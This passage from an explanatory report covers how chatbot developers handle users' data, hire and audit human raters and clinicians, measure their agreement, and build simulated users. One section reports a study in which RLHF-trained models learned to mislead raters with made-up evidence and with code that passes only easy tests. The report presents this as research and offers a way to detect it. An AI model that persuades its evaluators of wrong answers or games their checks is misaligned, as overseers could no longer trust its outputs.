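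In 2025, a judge approved a comparable sale, that of the genetic-testing company 23andMe to a nonprofit led by one of its founders. The buyer promised that customers could still delete their data at any time, according to KIOS's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025). The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of 23andMe's privacy statement since 2007 had warned of a possible sale. Character.AI's users had no such consistent warning. But 23andMe's customers did not have to read the statement, so many may have been just as surprised.

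Saubestre argues that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. Buyers have a financial reason to resist this. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, its privacy ombudsman recommended asking customers for opt-in consent. Barnes & Noble, the buyer, replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction," according to Crowell & Moring. A developer can avoid the conflict by promising at the start that, in a sale, it will delete a user's training conversations unless the user agrees to the transfer, and by giving users time to download what they want to keep.

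### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Removing a conversation's influence from a model is harder than deleting the stored conversation, because training adjusts the same billions of numbers for every example and no part of the model holds only one user's data. A rating can influence the reward model, the language model and any successor that learns from the language model's answers, and deleting only the original record leaves all three unchanged.

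Retraining without the withdrawn data is certain to remove its influence, but it takes too much computation to do for each request. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that requires less. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, a single request takes about a twentieth of the computation needed for full retraining.

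The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 50 people withdraw and their records are spread at random across the 20 parts, about 1.5 parts (20 × 0.95⁵⁰) can be expected to contain no withdrawn record. The developer must retrain the models for the other 18 or 19. Each model also learns from less data, which may make the combined answers worse.

Developers can instead train a finished model to suppress the unwanted material. This is much cheaper but hard to verify, since a model that does not repeat a confession in a hundred tests might still repeat it in the next. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting minors' Character.AI chats would not prove that they were gone from the models. The European Data Protection Board accepts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

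The board's opinion also allows regulators a stronger remedy, which is to order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. In the United States, as Jones recounts, the FTC required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo in 2022 to destroy models built with the data of children under 13, and the photo company Everalbum to destroy models built with biometric data. The states cited such cases when they asked Judge Shannon to exclude sensitive chats, and the models trained on them, from the Character.AI sale. They had reason to include the models, since Kentucky had accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Destroying a model makes sense when a company has broken the law on a large scale, but a regulator is unlikely to order it because one user withdrew consent.

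Users can withdraw a conversation completely only before a model is trained on it, so a developer can hold new conversations for, say, 30 days before using them. After that, the developer can honestly promise only to delete its copy and leave the conversation out of future training, since existing models will not change. The developer also needs a record of which conversations went into which model. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept such records, including the consents and policies that applied, so this is feasible for a company of its size.

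Protecting users' identities can make it harder to delete their chats when they ask. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before reviewers read them, which protects users if a reviewer is curious or careless. But it then keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. A developer can keep deletion possible by replacing the account name with a random code and giving the key to a small team that handles deletion requests and never reads the chats.

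### People who never used the product

A woman who asks a chatbot how to deal with her brother's drinking can consent to training on her own information but not on his. He does not know that the conversation exists, so he cannot opt out of training. In the EU, he has rights over information about him, and his drinking may count as health data. A company that relies on explicit consent to use such data has it only from the woman.

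Removing the brother's name gives him only limited protection. Saubestre warns that months of detailed chats can identify people even after a company removes names, and that AI makes sensitive traits easier to infer. The woman may have mentioned her brother's employer, his divorce and the town where he lost his driving licence, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise him.

The company also can't rely on the brother to complain. A search for a common first name might return thousands of conversations, and the company would have to ask him for more personal details to find the right one. Before training, the company should therefore remove conversations that are mainly about another person's health, sex life or alleged crimes. If the model needs training on such situations, a writer can invent a family with a similar problem.

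## Hiring and training raters, including clinicians

A model can practise on invented scenarios, such as a family with a drinking problem, but somebody has to judge its answers. Hired raters can do this without any user's private conversation entering the training set. The developer also chooses who the raters are, what they see and how long they have, which it can't do when users click a thumbs-up. But it has to write down what a good answer is and check that the raters interpret the description the same way.

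The work usually runs in this order:

1. Write guidelines that define good and bad answers.
2. Recruit candidates and screen them with a test.
3. Train the successful ones on worked cases.
4. Collect judgements, with several raters on at least some of the answers.
5. Measure how far the raters agree.
6. Settle the disputes.
7. Audit the finished data.

Disputes often expose a gap in the guidelines, so most projects go through parts of the list more than once.

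### Writing the guidelines

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the guidelines OpenAI used to test its early instruction-following models. Answers were supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the guidelines gave examples of each. For instance, a helpful answer responds to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and does not assume that "football" means the American game.

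When these aims conflicted, raters in most cases had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. Outside high-stakes subjects such as therapy, medical advice or loan applications, they could choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Raters had followed a different order of priorities when they produced the training data, putting helpfulness first. The researchers therefore tested the trained model against a different standard from the one the reward model had learned. They did this deliberately because they had not yet decided when a model should refuse a request. A developer who does the same should at least record which version of the guidelines applied to each judgement.

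Guidelines work better when raters judge things they can see in an answer. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because raters had to guess how people would use it. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer insulted a protected group or contained violent content.

Asking raters separate questions can also produce more agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they weighed helpfulness and safety together, but 69% of the time on helpfulness and about 67% on safety when they judged the two separately. Someone still has to weigh helpfulness against safety, but the developer can do it once and write it down instead of leaving it to each rater.

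More recent guidelines run to many pages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of just over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The raters scored each answer on five scales, including correctness and clarity, with a written description of every point on each scale. They ticked boxes for specific faults, such as an unjustified refusal, and then chose between two answers.

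The same guidelines list prompts that raters must skip, including every request for medical, legal or financial advice. One example is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. Skipping these prompts is sensible for raters without clinical training. But a developer who trains a reward model on this dataset alone has no judgements about some of the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm, and needs to get those judgements from clinicians.

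### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI screened its contractors in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked sets of answers, and the cut-off for both was roughly 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, with a cut-off of about 6 out of 7. Finally, they said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for, since OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group.

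Screening did not make the raters agree with one another more often. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test, and those raters agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The test may still have improved the judgements, because it selected for sensitivity and for agreement with the researchers. It also meant OpenAI picked people who already judged much as its researchers did.

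On a short test, too many candidates pass or fail by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 15 out of 20. A candidate who would answer 60% of such questions correctly in the long run passes about one time in eight, and one who would answer 75% correctly fails more than a third of the time. With 100 questions and the same 75% pass mark, the weaker candidate almost never passes. Developers can give a short test first, then a longer paid one to those who pass.

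*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a lighter approach, which Anthropic used to collect its early helpfulness data. The company invited US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, to chat with its models about anything they liked. At each turn, workers saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from it. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and did not test their choices. Early in the project, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

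Anthropic later compared the workers' choices with its researchers' and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, which it called poor. It had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Workers who did not spend a few seconds testing a link were unlikely to spend half an hour in a library checking a claim.

Good writing is even weaker evidence of good judgement when the subject is technical. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, professional software engineering experience for code, and fluency for questions in other languages.

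### Training raters and collecting their judgements

New raters learn most from worked cases, each with a conversation, two or more answers, the right verdict and the reason for it. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks for a diet plan. One answer gives an excellent plan but ignores the tablets. The other gives a shorter plan and urges him to call his doctor before he goes another day without them. Under the guidelines, the second answer might be better because the first ignores a risk to his health. Trainees should choose before they see the official verdict, since almost anyone will agree with it afterwards.

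During collection, a few habits prevent avoidable errors:

- The developer shows the answers in random order and hides which model wrote them.
- Raters give a short reason for each choice. Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 words.
- Raters can reject both answers. Without this option, the better of two dangerous answers enters the data as a winner.
- Several people judge the same answer. Wang and colleagues used three to five for every pair.

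The company that supplies the raters can also affect the ratings. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while Translated's tended towards "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality. A developer who uses two suppliers can check whether their raters judge differently by having both rate some of the same answers.

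### Measuring agreement

A raw agreement rate overstates how consistently raters judge, because two people who guess will also agree quite often. If two clinicians each chose 60 of the same 100 answers at random and marked them as undesirable, they would still agree on about 52 of the 100 on average.

| | Second clinician: undesirable | Second clinician: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: undesirable | 47 | 13 |
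| First clinician: acceptable | 13 | 27 |

They agree on 47 + 27 = 74 answers. If both had marked 60% at random, they would have agreed that an answer was undesirable 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and acceptable 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), or 52% in all. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

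Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

The same 74% agreement is much weaker evidence of consistent judgment when most answers get the same verdict. If both clinicians marked 80% of the answers as undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.19. When raters choose between two answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so Anthropic's 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 and the 72.6% among OpenAI's screened raters to about 0.45.

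When raters use a scale, developers often report weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common version, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Published values are hard to compare because some researchers calculate them on all the judgements and others only on those they kept. The table includes figures from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which examined two existing datasets, and from *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes how NVIDIA built one of them.

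| Dataset and source | Which judgements | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences* | Four raters' choices for every pair | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences* | Three to five raters' choices for every pair | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, in NVIDIA's account | Helpfulness scores, before quality control | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, in NVIDIA's account | Helpfulness scores, after quality control | 0.706 |
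| HelpSteer3-Preference, in Wang and colleagues | Choices, after quality control | 0.890 |

Quality control for both NVIDIA datasets included keeping only the three most similar judgements of each item. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also dropped any pair on which those three differed by more than two points. They attribute the high kappa partly to this filtering and partly to stricter recruitment.

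The filtering alone can produce high agreement. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so a developer who kept the three most similar verdicts would get perfect agreement from people who hadn't read the answers. NVIDIA's raters did read the answers, and some of the judgements it removed were careless. But a kappa of 0.89 after filtering doesn't show how much the raters originally agreed, so a developer should ask for the figure from before filtering.

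### Settling disputes

The simplest rule is to follow the majority. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With 15 such raters, it would be right 95% of the time.

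Raters' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same answers and are misled by the same things. Suppose a confident falsehood fools every rater in 20% of the answers, and each rater is right about 87.5% of the others. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right 77% of the time, only slightly worse than if their mistakes were independent, but adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. Raters also agree perfectly on the answers that fool them all, so kappa doesn't detect these errors.

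How to handle a disagreement between raters depends on what caused it. If one rater noticed a wrong dose and two did not, a senior reviewer can look up the dose and overrule the majority. If the raters read an instruction differently, the developer can rewrite the instruction and collect those judgements again. But two careful raters may disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying at all. The developer then has to choose a policy and take responsibility for it, or keep both verdicts and train the reward model to predict how raters will divide.

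Dropping the disputed answers is cheaper, and it can be harmless when raters disagree about two equally good summaries of a film. It does more damage when people disagree most about the most serious cases, as a group of psychiatrists did in a study described below. A developer who dropped the disputed answers in that study would tend to lose examples about suicide and keep ones about attention problems.

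### Auditing the finished data

Developers can audit raters for problems that agreement rates miss by inserting answers with known errors, or by asking the same question twice some weeks apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give a rating without holding a real opinion, especially on questions of value. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

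That is a large effect for a step that developers may treat as routine cleaning. The filtered verdicts may not be better, because a person who gives different answers on different days may be careless or may see both sides. Developers should compare the results with and without the filter before excluding anyone.

Raters may also use AI to do the work. Wang and colleagues let their raters use search engines but banned language models, and both suppliers took steps to enforce the ban. A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice is hard to catch, because the choice will usually look reasonable. The developer then gets the chatbot's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for, including any bias the chatbot has toward its own style. Wang and colleagues note this bias in GPT-4.

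If raters copied their verdicts from an AI model, their agreement with each other would probably rise. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 paid participants judged 900 answers, and each person's verdicts agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the human average much better, at 0.58. A sudden rise in agreement among human raters is therefore a reason to look at how they work. A developer will learn more by talking live with a few raters about their recent choices than by using software that tries to recognise AI writing.

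Outsiders can rarely carry out such an audit. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that, after 2022, the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were or how the raters were trained. Publishing each rater's judgments, without names, would help. NVIDIA first released only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added the individual scores.

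### What clinicians contributed at OpenAI

A careful rater without clinical training can tell whether a reply to someone who hears voices is kind, but not whether it is clinically sound. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries.

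OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. Clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, analysed the model's answers and rated their safety. This is a broader job than choosing between two replies. If both replies would frighten a man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, a rater comparing them can only pick the less frightening one, while a clinician can write the reply he needs. Physicians have also written scoring rules for AI graders.

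Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 answers to hard conversations and compared a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models.

| Subject | Sample size | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and the announcement does not give the underlying rates. A drop from 50 undesired answers per 100 to 30 is a 40% reduction, and so is a drop from 5 to 3, but the first leaves ten times as many undesired answers. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so even the underlying rates would not apply to ordinary use.

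OpenAI is also reporting its own results. It calls the clinicians who graded the answers independent, but it drew them from a network that advises it, and it defined what counted as a good answer. Unlike GPT-4o, the new model had been trained to follow those definitions, so part of the gain may reflect the choice of standard. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether the clinicians knew which model had written which answer. An outside group would have to choose its own conversations and clinicians, and hide the models' names, to settle how much the new model improved.

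The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of verdicts, a level of agreement OpenAI describes as fair. If they marked 60% of the answers as undesirable, as in the example above, kappa would be about 0.40 to 0.52. OpenAI does not publish the actual share, so readers cannot calculate the real kappa from the announcement.

### Why psychiatrists disagree about the same reply

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of such disagreement. They wrote 90 messages about mental health, from mild to severe, and collected answers to each from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm, without knowing which model had written them.

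Agreement between raters was poor on every quality. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, a value under 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. The overall value was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the answers and the rest from the raters and error.

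Averaging helps here to some extent. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three psychiatrists the formula gives 0.525, the value that Jafari and colleagues report, and it would take nine to reach 0.75. Few developers could afford to have nine psychiatrists rate each answer. The formula also estimates only how repeatable the average is, and here the average was sometimes a score that no rater thought was right.

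The clearest disagreement was over whether an answer conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of the answers at 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, the score for a half-adequate reply, even though one psychiatrist thought the reply was good and the other thought it lacked something essential.

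In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat," and the third cared most about whether the reply would suit people from different cultures. All three views are reasonable, and training on the average of their ratings would hide the choice between them.

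The raters also disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other subjects. Their scores differed from an answer's average score by about 0.60 points on suicide, compared with 0.46 on attention disorders. The gap is statistically significant but small.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession would judge. The measure of agreement also falls when the answers are of similar quality, and these came from capable models that mostly scored well. Jafari and colleagues describe their scales as running from 1 for worst to 5 for best, but they interpret high scores on the two harm scales as more harmful. If the raters' form had the same ambiguity, it may have caused some of their disagreement about harm.

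Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. In *VERA-MH* (2026), clinicians judged the safety of simulated conversations using a rubric whose designers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support replies. They agreed well on how soothing the replies were (a kappa of 0.80) but only moderately on how far the replies endorsed the user (0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64), which suggests that experts may not catch sycophancy reliably.

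Narrow questions can miss whether a reply helps. Clinicians will nearly always agree on whether a reply mentions a crisis line, but a chatbot can learn to mention one in a reply that makes the person close the chat. Developers therefore need some narrow questions with reliable answers and at least one broad question, such as whether the reply would have helped, and they need to keep each clinician's verdict separate.

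### Participants who rate their own conversations

Most raters judge replies to messages that somebody else wrote. Developers can instead recruit participants to hold their own conversations and rate them as they go, as Anthropic's workers did. These participants know what they meant by their questions, and researchers can ask them who they are, information that a thumbs-up on a product doesn't provide.

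*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) applied this to people from many countries. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants, whom researchers recruited through the survey site Prolific, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored more than 68,000 replies. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, puts the number of countries at 75 and describes the procedure:

- Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and their use of AI. They also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave.
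- They opened a conversation and rated replies from several models.
- The model with the highest rating took over the rest of the conversation, and participants rated two of its replies at each later turn.

PRISM's British and American groups each included a sample of 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. A code links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can look for differences between groups, such as older and younger people, that an average would hide. PRISM concentrated on values and controversial subjects, where such differences are most likely.

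Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a newer dataset that is larger and less dominated by English. They collected 233,319 comparisons for Meta from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four replies. Some conversations opened with a set question and others with the rater's own, and raters wrote every later message themselves. At least ten people judged the same replies for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

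Before collecting the data, the researchers measured how much people differ. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries, and showed each of them 20 everyday requests with four possible replies. The replies varied in whether they leaned towards tradition and religion or secular reasoning, and in whether they stressed personal freedom or security. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people who favoured each combination of these values. A developer who gave all Indians one style of answer and all French people another would misjudge many of both. Demographic factors can also predict how people judge whether a conversation is safe, as they did in the DICES dataset, which Jafari and colleagues cite.

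Recruiting varied raters is not enough if the replies they choose from are all alike. Some people who write about struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith. If all four replies they are shown are secular, their choice reveals only which one they dislike least. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, four replies sampled from a model in the usual way did not include one that leaned towards tradition, or one that leaned towards security.

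To fix this, they asked one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on the varied sets also learned the intended values far better, although in that experiment an AI model made the choices and judged the results.

Participants like these still have less at stake than real users. Someone on Prolific can describe a quarrel with a sister, real or invented, but doesn't have to call her afterwards. PRISM's conversations also averaged 3.4 turns, too short to show how a chatbot treats someone who has talked to it every night for a month.

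### When a wrong answer persuades the rater

Raters judge a stranger's problem without knowing the person's circumstances. If a woman asks for help writing a firm letter to her landlord, for example, a rater may reward the firmest draft without knowing that the landlord is her uncle. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari's study made a similar point about risk, which depends on how isolated users are, whom they might consult and what they do next, none of which appears in the text.

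Raters can also miss errors in the responses they judge, and RLHF can make those errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained small models further with RLHF and asked people to judge 250 items per task from before and after that training.

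Researchers in one study hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork for a reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten computing and engineering students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. None of the raters knew which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

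| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each program | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

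Raters approved of the trained models 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained reading models produced more convincing made-up evidence, and arguments for wrong answers that did not contradict themselves. The programming model learned to pass the simple tests that people write in a hurry, and its code became harder to read. The raters kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before.

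A majority vote would make this worse, because voting improves accuracy only when individual raters are right more than half the time. If three raters judge independently and each accepts a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, a majority will accept it 72% of the time.

The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's, and tight time limits. The passages would take perhaps 15 minutes to read in full, so the raters had to search them for a few lines. More time would probably have helped, but Wen and colleagues did not test how much. The reward does seem to be the cause, because when they trained models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

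To test for this, a developer can have experts check a random sample of the answers that raters approved, with no time limit, before and after each round of training. If the raters' approval rate rises but the experts' does not, the model is learning to persuade the raters.

### Pay and distress

Budgets usually determine time limits, so pay affects quality as well as fairness. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 for an hour of continuous work. Zhang and colleagues report paying $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Both were research projects, so these rates may be a poor guide to pay for ordinary commercial rating work.

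Paying raters for correct verdicts makes sense only when somebody knows the correct answer. Paying them to agree with the majority on matters of taste would lead them to guess what others will choose, so agreement would rise even if their own preferences differed. Paying by the task rewards speed. Anthropic found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, while workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster.

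Scale AI and Translated, which sell raters' work, have described their pay and working conditions, but neither company's account includes an hourly figure. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs and offers an anonymous hotline for complaints. Translated reportedly pays active raters at least the local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work, and lets them appeal against bad reviews.

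A developer should ask its supplier how much raters take home per hour worked, including the lowest-paid tenth. A rater who earns $15 an hour for eight hours of approved tasks, but also spends two unpaid hours taking a qualifying test and waiting for work, really earns $12 an hour. The developer can fix this by paying for tests, training and time lost to its own delays. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, workers pointed out that one kind of model responded more slowly, and Anthropic raised their pay for working with it. The workers could raise the problem because the researchers had invited them to a shared chat channel.

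Some of the work is also unpleasant, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests requires people to read them. Anthropic asked its workers to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, to pick the more harmful of two, so that conversations grew steadily more harmful. It collected more than 40,000 such comparisons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA instead removed unsafe material before raters saw it, and Wang and colleagues foresaw no particular risk to the raters. That protects the raters on that project, but a company that releases a chatbot to the public still needs people to judge replies about abuse and suicide.

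Raters who read distressing material should know what the job involves before they accept it. They need to be able to skip an item or stop for the day without losing pay, which is difficult when they are paid by the task. The developer can limit the hours anyone spends on such material, mix it with ordinary work, and pay for counselling that continues after the contract ends. Clinicians need these protections too, since reading two hundred messages about suicide in a week is hard even for experienced professionals. Confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow raters to discuss the work with a therapist or doctor.

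## Building and checking simulated users

A developer can let an untested model talk to a thousand simulated people in despair without hurting anyone, and no clinician has to read two hundred messages about suicide in a week. Simulated users also let Williams and colleagues study how a model learns to exploit people. These advantages matter little if simulated people don't behave like real ones, and several 2026 studies measured how closely their behavior matches.

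### Three designs

The simplest way to build a simulated user is to prompt a general-purpose model to play one, giving it a goal and perhaps a personality. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tried three versions of this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The plainest gave the model its role, its goal and advice such as not being too detailed. Another opened each conversation with a real person's first message and let the model write the rest of the user's messages. The most elaborate added a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience.

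A simulator made by prompting an assistant model needs no human data, but it tends to keep writing like a helpful assistant. Its messages are clearer, more complete and more cooperative than those many people write.

A developer with access to real conversations can instead train a model to write the user's side. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. An AI model first read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, such as a shorter version of a text. The simulator then learned to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. A simulator trained this way holds back information and makes ambiguous requests, as people do, but it produces no ratings.

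*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden state to the user simulator. This state is a private note about the assistant's last answer, which the simulator writes before each message. The note contains a thought, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instruction, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), a few words of feedback and a rating from 1 to 5.

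Real logs contain no such notes, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and write 238,636 notes. It labelled 14% of the reactions as critiques, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. The simulator's ratings are therefore based on an AI model's guesses about what people thought.

Naous and colleagues checked the guesses against real users' ratings of 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Ratings from their three simulators correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators of the same sizes. The hidden state helps, but even a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

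### A training loop

An example conversation from Naous and colleagues, in which the user wants help building a browser extension, shows how an assistant can learn from such a simulator:

1. The developer takes a goal from the logs and gives it to the simulator but not to the assistant, which has to work out what the user wants.
2. The conversation opens with a request, and the assistant answers.
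3. The simulator writes its private note, then its next message. In the example it rates the first answer 2, because the assistant misunderstood the setup, but types only "try something different".
4. The conversation continues. The second answer contains faulty code and gets a 1, and the third gives useful instructions and gets a 5.
5. The average of the ratings, (2 + 1 + 5) / 3 or about 2.7, becomes the reward signal.
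6. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same goal. If three others averaged 3.3, 3.7 and 4.0, this one would be below the group's mean of 3.4, and training would make its answers less probable.
7. The updated assistant starts the next round.

Suh and colleagues used a similar loop but took the reward from two AI graders, which saw the user's goal and scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10. Naous and colleagues compared two sources of reward, the simulator's private ratings and a separate grader, on a small assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the assistant's answers met 28.8% of the requirements in WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Training raised this to 41.4% with the private ratings and 41.1% with the grader. The private ratings needed less than half the computing.

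Ratings from a prompted simulator produced almost the same result, 40.5%. At this scale, having a simulator mattered far more than the choice of simulator. However, an AI model scored these tests, and no people tried the assistants.

A single model that acts as both user and judge can also miss failures that a user wouldn't see. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to base the notes only on what a user could observe. This makes the ratings more realistic, but the simulated user won't notice a booking that silently failed, so the developer still needs a separate grader to catch such failures.

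### Where simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers, and had 451 people play the customers. They then had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks, with the same agent.

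| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

The difference in the last row equals about 23 of the 165 tasks. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one tends to supply the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. When the agent makes a mistake, real customers sometimes get angry, but simulated ones more often politely try something else.

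Simulated ratings were also too high on some measures. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the length of the scale, and it also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again. But it scored task completion slightly lower than people did, so a developer can't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

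Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour with a prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator in the main study scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

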